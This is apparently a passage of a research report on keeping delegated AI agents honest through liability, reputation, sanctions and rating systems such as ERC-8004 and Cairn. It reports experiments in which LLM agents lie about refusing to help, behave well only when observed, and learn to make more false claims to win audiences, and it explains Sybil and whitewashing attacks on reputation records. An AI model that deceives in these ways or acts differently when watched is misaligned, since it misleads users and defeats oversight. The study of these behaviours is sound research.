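Part of the blame may fall on the developer, which can respond by training the model to refuse. But any blame that people assign to the machine deters nobody, because the machine bears no penalty. Blame can deter human delegates. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher in which delegation shifted punishment onto the delegates, who responded by choosing fairer outcomes. Outcomes were about as fair with delegation as without it.

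It is less clear that other people excuse delegators. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI share responsibility, people assign more of it to the person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers shifted slightly less responsibility from a selfish decision-maker to an adviser when the adviser was an AI.

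However, people do not seem to punish others just for delegating a decision. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated a partner about as well when the partner had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over the decision at random.

However, a deterrent works only if the delegator expects to bear the loss, and someone who gave a vague instruction may expect to escape blame. If a tax authority has to prove that a person ordered a false return, "report 0 income" is good evidence but "get me the best result" is not. The law can make escape harder by holding the person liable for whatever the machine files, so that the wording no longer matters. In the example, a fine of 2 is enough to deter a liar who bears the whole loss. If the machine bears half of both the fine and the lost standing, the fine has to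 be 22. If the law puts the whole fine on the person, 11 is enough, even though the machine still bears half of the lost standing.

Liability for results is hard on careful users whose software cheats without their knowledge. They can choose a more honest model only if they can find out which models cheat. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, and expected developers to pay more. It also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator gets too much of the blame. One way to share liability is to let the victim claim the full amount from either the user or the developer, who then settle their shares between themselves. This is harder with open models, whose developers may be far away or have no money.

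Designers could also make it harder for users to disown a machine's lies. Han and colleagues call for research on mechanisms that are built into an agent or control it while it acts. A simple one would be to have the user approve each factual claim before the machine sends it. The user would then have to endorse an explicit statement instead of only setting a vague goal. In Köbis's experiments, about 75% of people were honest when they had to specify what the machine would report, compared with 12 to 16% when they only set a goal. Approving every claim would take up some of the time that delegation saves, so it makes most sense for the few claims that money depends on, such as the income on a tax return or the mileage of a used car.

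## Whether artificial agents respond to reputation and sanctions

Holding owners liable gives them a reason to choose honest software, but owners cannot read every message their agents send. Reputation and fines would work better if the agents themselves lied less when lying no longer benefited them. Some agents may not react at all. In Yang and colleagues' market, for example, the merchants mostly kept fabricating while their ratings fell. Other agents may react by hiding their misconduct and continuing it.

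Researchers have tested how machines respond to gossip, punishment and competition for customers. Most of these tests measure cooperation, and only a few measure whether the machines tell the truth.

### Gossip among agents told to be selfish

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gossip makes selfish LLM agents cooperate. Nine agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each meets every other agent only once, so nobody can repay a favour directly. Each agent is told that it is self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that only its own payoff matters. After each turn, the recipient posts a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

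Suppose that agents help anyone who has no reported refusal and never help anyone else. A donor who always helps gives up c now, receives b on the next turn as recipient, gives up c again, and so on. If each payoff counts d times as much as the one before it, this is worth

(db − c)/(1 − d²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on, so a donor does at least as well by helping when d is at least c/b (0.2 here). Without gossip, nobody hears about a refusal, so refusing is always the better choice. Refusing is also better if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so a good reputation is worthless in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

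The table shows how often donors helped when d was 0.99. Zhu and colleagues divide the models into chat models and reasoning models, which they expect to think more strategically.

| Model | Type | No gossip, open-ended game | Gossip, open-ended game | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
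| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model in the open-ended game. The reasoning models followed the theory closely, while GPT-4o Mini often helped even when it had nothing to gain. Each average comes from only five runs, so some are imprecise, such as the one for Qwen3 with gossip, which has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

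DeepSeek's reasoning model also responded to how much the future mattered. It never helped when the prompt set d at 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, but it helped on 80% of turns at 0.5 and on every turn at 0.99. GPT-4o Mini helped on at least 99% of turns at all three values.

This is good evidence that some LLM agents respond to reputation, but they behave well only when others will hear about it. In the open-ended game with d at 0.99, DeepSeek's reasoning model always helped when the recipient would publish a report and never helped when nobody else would find out. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' terms, it behaved like a hypocrite. Agents like this would be honest in a marketplace only when their conduct would be reported.

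### How much the prompt does

Every run lasted 36 rounds, but in one version the prompt said the game would continue indefinitely, and in the other it said the game would end after round 36. Changing these few lines of text was enough to turn DeepSeek's reasoning model from always helping to never helping. An agent in a real market would have to estimate for itself how long it would stay in business.

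The prompt also reminds donors that the recipient's message will stay on a public log that all future agents can see. Yang's merchants needed a similar reminder before they connected their falling ratings with their conduct. The reminder may explain why reputation worked so much better for Zhu's agents.

The main version of the prompt names the textbook methods for solving such games. When Zhu and colleagues removed this hint from the open-ended game, average cooperation across the eight models fell only from 86% to 83%, but Gemini's rose from 60% to 91% and Llama's fell from 94% to 58%. They did not make this comparison in games with a known end. The hint for those games is to reason backwards from the last round, which leads to refusing, so it may account for some of the refusals there.

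Zhu and colleagues describe RepuNet, a system that Ren and others proposed in 2025. Its agents update numerical reputation scores from their own encounters and from gossip, and use the scores to decide whether to keep a connection. According to Zhu and colleagues, RepuNet relies on placing some altruistic agents in the population at the start. Its success therefore shows less about what purely selfish agents would do.

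### Better goods, but not always better profits

Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six sellers and six buyers. Each seller supplies high or low quality, and each buyer chooses a seller and buys a customised product for 3 or a standard one for 1. High quality costs the seller 1 more, whichever product the buyer chooses. A buyer gains 3 from a high-quality customised product and nothing from a low-quality one, but at least 1 from any standard product. The standard product is therefore safer unless the seller has a good record.

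With public reviews, sellers running on DeepSeek's reasoning model supplied high quality 99% of the time, compared with 11% without reviews. Buyers chose the customised product 95% of the time, up from 8%, and both sides earned more. Reviews raised quality for all eight models, though only from 0% to 13% for GPT-4o Mini and from 82% to 83% for o4-mini.

Better quality did not always raise sellers' earnings, however. With reviews, sellers running on Kimi K2 supplied high quality 99% of the time, but buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time, and the sellers' average payoff per round fell from 1.05 to 0.76. Sellers earned less with reviews under four of the eight models. Sellers benefit from a good record only if buyers trust it enough to spend more, and some of these buyers did not.

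The sellers in this market make no claims about their goods, so it tests whether they cheat on quality but not whether they lie. It still tests reputation better than Lei and colleagues' market, where every item sold regardless of the seller's rating.

Gossip had less effect in a third game, where investors hand money to a partner, the money triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Agents running on Kimi K2 invested nothing with or without gossip, while agents running on DeepSeek's reasoning model invested nothing without gossip and 70% of their money with it.

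### What agents report about one another

In all these games, reputation depends on agents telling one another what happened. Zhu and colleagues analysed these messages in a version of the donation game where both partners decide at the same time whether to help. When the partner had refused, reasoning models used a negative tone in 42.6% of their messages and chat models in 38.2%. The rest were neutral or positive, though a neutral message can still warn others if it says what happened.

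Some messages were false. An agent running on Gemini thanked a donor for cooperating when he had refused, and one running on Qwen3 accused a donor of refusing when he had helped. Neither agent had an obvious reason to lie, so these may have been mistakes.

Agents had no reason to tell the truth either. In the theory, what a recipient says about a donor does not affect the recipient's own income, now or later. If reporting reduced that income even slightly, a selfish recipient would stay silent, for the same reason that volunteers stop investigating in Sarkadi and colleagues' simulations.

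The game also makes reporting much easier than it would be at work, because the recipient always learns what the donor did and has to publish something. The results therefore don't show how often agents would notice a colleague's cheating, or report it if they could keep quiet. That probably depends heavily on the model, since GPT-4.1 and its successor GPT-5.2 responded in opposite ways when a company told them to suppress evidence of crimes. A company that tested its reporting system on one model would have to test it again after an upgrade.

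Readers also have to understand a report. Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the prompt did not say what the digits meant, average cooperation fell from 86% to 43%. It rose to 77% when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative. o4-mini cooperated 20% of the time without the explanation and 99% of the time with it.

The agents seem to rely on what they learned in training about praise, blame and reputation, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The donation game is decades old, so a model may also have read how cooperation works in it. The digits are a partial check on that possibility. Cooperation still collapsed although the game stayed the same, so familiarity with the game was not enough to sustain cooperation for most models. But the experiment does not show how agents would cope with a market whose customs they had never read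 about.

### Lying about one's own conduct

In another experiment, donors could also publish their own account of what they had done, true or false. The recipient still published a report, so a donor who lied risked being contradicted. This experiment is one of the few tests of whether LLM agents tell the truth when their reputation is at stake.

The table shows how often donors helped and how often their accounts were true. The last column is an estimate of how many refusals they falsely reported as help, assuming that donors who helped always said so.

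| Model | Donors helped | True accounts | Refusals reported as help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | No refusals |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | About half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 92% | 91% | Nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 73% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Kimi K2 | 22% | 49% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | Nearly all |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | 64% |

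Zhu and colleagues emphasise the high honesty rates of the models that cooperated, but those models rarely had anything to hide. GPT-4o Mini's accounts were true 91% of the time mainly because it helped 92% of the time, and it seems to have lied about almost every refusal. A platform that measured honesty by the share of true statements would rate GPT-4o Mini far above Llama 4 Maverick, although both seem to have lied whenever they had something to hide. The estimates for GPT-4o Mini and o4-mini are rough because they rest on few refusals.

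Letting donors give their own accounts also seems to have weakened the effect of gossip. Cooperation fell from 69% to zero for Qwen3, from 94% to 15% for Llama and from 73% to 22% for Kimi K2. One Qwen3 agent refused to help and claimed to have cooperated. It explained that it expected the recipient to report the refusal truthfully, but thought others would be unsure which account to believe. If this reasoning is common, a market may do better to leave a seller's own account out of its record.

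Zhu and colleagues call such lying short-sighted because the models that lied most earned least. That comparison is weak evidence, since those agents mostly played with others that refused to help, and even an honest agent among them would have earned little. Better evidence comes from their test with two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism. For most models, these two earned less than the regular agents.

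### Training a machine to care about its name

LLM agents start with a lot of knowledge about reputation, whereas a reinforcement learner has to learn from scratch, through its rewards, that a good reputation is useful.

One way to encourage cooperation is to make a good reputation part of the reward. Wu and Silva (2026) did this in *Gossip Agents*, with 15 learners playing a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Each learner forms opinions of the others from what it sees and may share them. A learner's reputation, between −1 and 1, is the population's average opinion of it, smoothed over time. Its reward in each round is its game payoff plus its reputation.

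Learners with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while those without it consistently defected. This is mostly because the reward included a term for reputation. Among cooperators with a perfect reputation, each learner gets 2 from the game and 1 for its reputation, a total of 3. A lone defector with the worst reputation gets 3 from the game but loses 1 for its reputation, a total of 2. Defecting therefore earns less than cooperating, even if nobody treats the defector any differently. How far gossip travelled had little effect on overall cooperation.

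Gossip mattered more in Wu and Silva's second game, where ten learners collect apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. Learners lose reputation if others see them take one of the last apples in view. They can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another learner, but they lose reputation if they use it on one in good standing. By the end of training, each learner collected more than 110 apples with reputation, compared with about 50 without it. The supply lasted longest when everyone shared opinions with everyone else.

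Sharing opinions with everyone also directed the beam most accurately at players with bad reputations, but it led to the least equal distribution of apples. Wu and Silva suggest that these players may have been unable to recover, because everyone could identify them and kept removing them. A market that removed every badly rated seller could have the same problem.

Both games measure only cooperation, because Wu and Silva assume that learners share their opinions truthfully. The games show that an owner can train a machine to value its reputation, much as Hughes and colleagues did with a penalty, but an owner who profits from the machine's lies has no reason to train it that way.

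### Finding the value of a good name

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) gave a learner no such bonus. The learner maximises only its own payoff from a donation game where donors can give any amount between 0 and 1. After each donation, the recipient rates the donor between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the learner that a high rating is good.

Ordinary learning methods do badly in this game. Giving reduces the learner's payoff immediately, while any benefit comes later from another player, so the learner has difficulty telling which donation led to it. Four standard methods learned to treat everyone the same. At least two of them gave almost nothing in the main test, including one designed to take reputation into account.

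Lin and colleagues' learner works out the connection in four steps:

1. It plays the game and records what the others do.
2. From these records, it builds a model of how each of the others gives and rates.
3. It replays the same meetings with these models in place of the real players.
4. It calculates how a small change in its own giving or rating would affect everyone's later behaviour and, through that, its own payoff. It then adjusts its behaviour in the direction that pays more.

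Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and the learner considers giving 0.1 more, which reduces its payoff by 0.1. According to its models, this would raise its rating by 0.05, which would lead each of two later partners to give 0.04 more. The learner would receive 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, which exceeds the 0.1 it loses, so it gives more. The full calculation also includes effects that pass through several other players before they return to the learner.

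In the main test, the learner played with an agent that always refused and another that gave more when both players had good ratings. It earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought. It learned on its own that a good rating was valuable and that it should treat the two partners differently. When each pair could meet only once, it earned 79%.

This learner responds to reputation only because doing so increases its income. In a prisoner's dilemma against two partners that used stern judging to rate others, it learned to take advantage of them when they were in good standing. It chose its own ratings with the same aim. One partner gave more when its own rating was good, so the learner gained by rating that partner highly, whether or not the partner deserved it. The ratings in this game have no fixed meaning, so they cannot be lies, but on a real platform the same method would learn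 to rate useful partners more highly than they deserve.

The other players followed fixed rules throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a selfish machine can fit into a society that already rewards good conduct. It does not show whether a society made up of such machines would keep rewarding good conduct.

### Choosing a group that can punish

Reputation works through other agents' later choices, whereas a sanction takes effect immediately. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and others with human participants. It tests whether LLM agents will join a group that can punish its members, and whether they will contribute once they join.

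Seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent first joins either a group with sanctions or one without. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which grows by 60% and is shared equally. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gives the recipient 1 token as a reward or takes away 3 as a punishment. Names change every round, so no agent can build a reputation. The prompt contains the rules but does not suggest a goal.

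If all seven join the group with sanctions and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. If the other six each spent one token on punishment, the seventh would lose 18. The group can therefore easily deter free-riding, but each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
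|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The people in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and 93% of them were in the group with sanctions by the end. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, are worse at cooperating than traditional ones. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, although its free-riding also rose at the highest reasoning setting. The two groups of models also differ in their developers and training, not only in reasoning.

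Zhu and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives. This fits both experiments fairly well. In theory, selfish agents in Piedrahita's game will contribute nothing, because nobody gains by paying to punish them. In Zhu's open-ended game with gossip, helping can benefit the helper, and the reasoning models mostly helped.

It is less clear whether sanctions changed the agents' conduct. The agents chose their own group, so those that preferred the group with sanctions may have been more willing to contribute anyway. The traditional models also rewarded others far more often than they punished them, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. The threat of punishment may still have deterred free-riding, but these models might have contributed just as much without it. To find out, researchers would have to assign agents to the two groups at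 random.

Where agents did punish, sanctions could greatly reduce payoffs. Agents running on o3-mini at high reasoning ended with an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Without sanctions, the same contributions would have left them with about 47.5, so sanctions reduced the average payoff by more than 10 tokens a round. Han and colleagues found the same problem in their welfare calculations.

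This experiment measures only cooperation, since the agents exchange no messages and have nothing to lie about. Its models are old, and they differ so much from one another that the results are weak evidence of how their successors would behave.

### Competing for customers who cannot check

El and Zou studied the opposite incentive, where a false claim may win customers and carries no penalty. They measured truthfulness directly. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote election statements and social media posts, as well as the sales pitches described in the first section, and learned from the messages that a simulated audience preferred. The audience saw only the messages and never learned whether they were true.

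The table gives the results of one training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. A model that did no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
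| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases. Qwen on social media had both the largest increase and the largest gain in popularity. But Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims, so a model can also learn to compete in other ways.

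El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate in sales contests by 6.3 points increased false claims by about 6%. The other method produced the 14% rise, which amounts to only about one more misleading pitch in every 300.

El and Zou tested the descriptions on people as well as simulated customers. Shown pairs of descriptions, people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. A company could therefore profit from this kind of training without noticing that it had also made its advertising slightly less honest. The training had this effect even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

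Both models are small, and GPT-4o decided which messages contained false claims, although human evaluators checked its accuracy. A bigger limitation for studying sanctions is that nobody punished false claims, so q in the first section's condition was zero. A useful next experiment would let some customers discover false claims after buying and withdraw their business. If training then reduced only the false claims that customers could check, the models would have learned to avoid getting caught.

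## Whether the reputation record can be kept honest

Ratings can warn customers about liars, but a rating can be as false as the product description it refers to. With software, one person can easily open thousands of accounts and have a language model write a different review for each. Laws can raise the penalty for fake reviews, but somebody still has to detect the fake reviews.

New identities make two kinds of abuse possible. In whitewashing, a seller with a bad record returns under a new name. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many and uses the extra names to praise itself or disparage a rival. Real customers with a single account may also have reasons to lie.

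### Starting again under a new name

In the first section's example, a lie earned 10 but risked standing worth 18, so the expected loss was 10.8 when others discovered 60% of lies. If a liar can restore lost standing for 5 by opening a new account, the expected loss falls to 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is less than the lie earns. Even if others discovered every lie, the liar would lose only 5 per lie.

For honesty to pay again at the same rate of discovery, starting over with a new account has to cost a seller at least 10/0.6, or about 16.7. That cost can be a fee or the business the seller loses while buyers distrust an account with no history.

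*Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes giving newcomers the highest starting reputation that is still worth less than the time and effort of opening a new account. Suppose an established seller's reputation is worth 18 and opening an account takes effort worth 5. Newcomers can then start with a reputation worth just under 5. An established seller caught lying loses the full 18 and gains nothing by returning under a new name, a practice called whitewashing. But every honest newcomer also starts about 13 below an established seller. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) describes the same conflict. In its model, welfare was highest when newcomers received the best reputation, but this prevented whitewashing only under limited conditions.

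### What distrust of newcomers costs

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that a large community cannot avoid this loss when renaming is free and people sometimes make mistakes. In their model, strangers meet in pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each period, newcomers replace some of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

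If nobody can change names, players can trust newcomers and punish only those who misbehaved in the previous period. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. In theory, players could still deter cheating by all refusing to cooperate forever after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

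A sturdier arrangement imposes dues on newcomers by having them cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect in return. Suppose that cheating gains a player 1 point and that a tenth of the players leave in each period. If established players always collected dues, a cheat who came back as a newcomer would lose 2 points when meeting an established player, and 1 point when meeting another newcomer, whom he could have exploited as an established player. That averages 1.9 points, and he has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so his expected loss is 1.71 points. Established players therefore need to collect dues only about 58% of the time to make cheating unprofitable.

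With these dues, the community gains about 5% less than it would from full cooperation, and Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement does significantly better. If a quarter of the players leave in each period, the loss rises to 14%. Distrust of newcomers could therefore cause larger losses among machines, whose owners may create and retire them much faster than people join and leave a market. The result concerns cooperation and assumes an accurate record of past actions, so false ratings would do further damage.

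In practice, newcomers do have to accept worse terms. Friedman and Resnick describe traders of playing cards who expect the person without a reputation to send the cards first. John Swanson's new eBay identities faced a discount of about $1.20 a lot. At that rate, a seller who took $15, sent nothing and came back under another name would have to sell 13 lots before the discounts cost him as much as he stole.

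An entry fee could replace dues, and it wastes nothing if the money goes to somebody else. But one fee cannot suit everybody. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. With the payoffs above, a fee would have to exceed 111 to deter a wealthy cheat. A poor player would stay away at that price, because a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 to them. A company that runs thousands of profitable agents is in the wealthy player's position.

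A deposit is fairer to honest newcomers because they get it back. But someone must decide who has misbehaved and should lose their deposit, which brings back the problem of the corrupt judge.

### When a reviewer gains by lying

Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, ask when a self-interested person tells the truth about somebody else. A gossip knows whether a target is trustworthy and reports to a receiver, who believes the report and then deals with the target. The gossip has a stake in how each of them does, positive for a friend and negative for a rival:

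gossip's payoff = stake in receiver × receiver's payoff + stake in target × target's payoff.

Gossip is honest if the truth leads to a higher payoff than a lie. Suppose, for example, that a review decides whether the buyer buys in Lei and colleagues' market. The buyer and the seller each gain 4 from an honest sale of a good item, but in a fraudulent sale the buyer loses 4 and the seller gains 6.

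| Reviewer's stake | Review of an honest seller | Review of a dishonest seller |
|---|---|---|
| In the buyer only | True | True |
| In the seller only | True | False |
| Equal positive stakes in both | True | False |
| Against the seller | False | True |
| None | No reason either way | No reason either way |

In the third row, someone who cares equally about both sides recommends the dishonest seller, because the seller gains more from the fraud than the buyer loses by buying.

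The result is even worse in the donation game. Help raises the target's payoff and lowers the donor's, however the target behaved before. A gossip who wants the target to get help will therefore always praise the target, and one who wants to protect the donor's payoff will always criticise, whatever the target did. Wu and colleagues show that the condition for honest reports on cooperators is the exact opposite of the condition for honest reports on defectors.

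The model leaves out the gossiper's own reputation and any wish to be honest, but the limited evidence still fits it. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Peters and Fonseca in which people lied more often to members of another group when the truth would have helped the listeners. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer who, after a sale went wrong, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. The LLM agents in Zhu and colleagues' gossip games had no stake in one another, so their reports are a poor guide to what competitors would write.

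### How liars gain standing in simulated groups

Real listeners do not believe everything they hear. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), listeners judge each message. The agents talk only about how honest they and others are, and each wants the highest possible reputation for honesty. Each also tells the truth at a fixed rate, so the simulation models truth-telling directly.

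A listener keeps two running totals for every agent, roughly the numbers of honest and dishonest statements it believes that agent has made. An agent with 8 honest statements and 2 lies on its record has an estimated honesty of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. One more suspected lie lowers that to 9/13, or 0.69. To judge whether a message is honest, the listener considers the speaker's reputation and how far the message differs from the listener's own opinion. Most agents also "blush" in 10% of their lies, which reveals that they are lying.

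A liar estimates what the listener already believes and reports a slightly altered version of it. It praises agents that have spoken well of it and disparages those that have not, so that listeners believe its allies and ignore its critics. Lying more often gives it more chances to steer opinion. If each lie shifts the listener's opinion only a little, a series of them could move it a long way without arousing suspicion.

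Ordinary agents choose partners and topics at random, strategic ones talk to the agents with the best reputations, egocentric ones prefer to talk about themselves, and others flatter or attack. Enßlin and colleagues report that echo chambers, self-deception and frozen group opinions emerge, though they warn that some effects may come from their modelling choices.

Groups can also go wrong without manipulative members. In *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation* (Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues, 2022), 50 ordinary agents sometimes lied but had no special strategy. False images still boosted some reputations, and agents that hid their opinions became strong traders of information. Agents came to agree with others through a fundamentally different process from the one that made them well informed. A platform therefore cannot assume that raters who agree are right.

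### Paying raters for the truth

Platforms that cannot check a rating can still compare it with other ratings. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to do this called peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well their rating predicts another rater's.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good product satisfies 80% of its buyers and a poor one 20%. A satisfied buyer should then expect another buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A dissatisfied buyer should put that probability at 0.32.

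The platform treats a report of "satisfied" as a forecast that the other rater has a 68% chance of reporting "satisfied", and a report of "dissatisfied" as a forecast that the chance is 32%. It pays $1 minus the squared error. A rater whose report matches the other one gets 1 − 0.32², about 90 cents, and a rater whose report doesn't match gets 1 − 0.68², about 54 cents. If the other rater is truthful, a satisfied buyer can expect 78 cents for telling the truth and 65 cents for lying. The same holds for a dissatisfied buyer, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.

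Unfortunately, honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If everybody reports "satisfied" regardless of experience, all reports match and everybody gets 90 cents, which is more than they get in the honest equilibrium. Anyone who then truthfully reports a bad experience gets 54 cents.

A platform can reduce this problem by paying raters according to how much more often they agree about the same product than about unrelated products. Truthful raters agree 68% of the time about the same product and 50% about different ones, a difference of 18 points. Raters who always say "satisfied" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

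Outside payments are harder to deal with. In the example, telling the truth earns a rater only 13 cents more than lying, so a seller could buy a false review for 14 cents. The platform can widen that gap by paying more, but the gap has to exceed what a false review is worth to the seller. The method also assumes that the raters are separate. An owner with two accounts can make their reports match, and software raters built on the same language model may agree because they make the same mistakes.

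### A public register for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and points to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores the scores that clients give. Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators.
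- The validation registry would store independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who repeat the work and have money at stake.

The validation registry could do most to expose false claims, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) notes that it holds little so far. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the other two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, but found no working version of the validation registry by then.

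| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
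| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered identities by October. Most registered agents were placeholders, so registrations alone are poor evidence of how many agents are working.

The rule against rating oneself is easy to evade because it applies to accounts, not the people behind them. An owner can fund a new account and use it to rate their own agent. Xiong and colleagues looked for this by grouping reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source does not prove a shared owner, since one service could fund many separate users. But reviewers in the largest groups also rated many agents with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

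Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the average score by about 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 11 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anybody lost money as a result. The median agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, so there was little to steal, although that was still 259 times the cost of a rating.

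A simple average also lets one reviewer outweigh all the others, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought the average to zero. Using a median would prevent this. Limiting scores to 100 would help less, because an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could still raise its average to 90 with ten perfect ratings, which would cost less than 3 cents on Base.

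ERC-8004's designers did not offer this average as a trustworthy score. In the specification, they warn against counting every reviewer and expect each user to choose which reviewers to count. That is reasonable, but users then need to know which reviewers are honest, and Xiong and colleagues found no existing system that could identify them.

They recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task, limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source, and requiring reviewers to put down a deposit they could lose. Payments alone would be weak evidence, because an owner can buy from himself and get the money back.

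### Ratings that fade

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present Cairn, a service where AI agents rate tools, data sources and other agents from 0 to 1. Cairn has no owner's deposit or trusted judge, and relies on the way it combines ratings. It calculates a score in three steps:

1. It adds up the good and bad evidence, starting from one unit of each. The evidence beyond these two units loses half its weight every three days.
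2. It divides the good evidence by the total to get an average.
3. It pulls the average towards 0.5, more strongly when there is little evidence. If n is the weight of the ratings that remain, the average counts for n/(n + 3) of the score.

A single liar can do little damage to a new agent's score, but a group can do a lot. One rating of 0 gives the agent an average of 1/3, but the average counts for only a quarter of the score, which becomes 0.458. Ten ratings of 0 in quick succession would bring the score down to 0.18.

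Fading keeps scores up to date when a service changes, but it also lets a liar whitewash its record without taking a new name. Nine days after those ten bad ratings, only an eighth of their weight remains, and if nobody has added another, the score is back to 0.44, compared with 0.5 for an unrated agent. Losing good standing for nine days deters a liar far less than the permanent loss in the first section's example.

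Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method, with slightly stronger pull towards 0.5, in simulations where agents asked one another for answers and rated the results:

- **Lying:** Some agents always answered wrongly but rated others truthfully. Cairn found almost all of them when agents chose partners at random or in proportion to their scores. The F1 measure, which is 1 when a test finds every liar and accuses nobody else, was 1.00 and 0.94.
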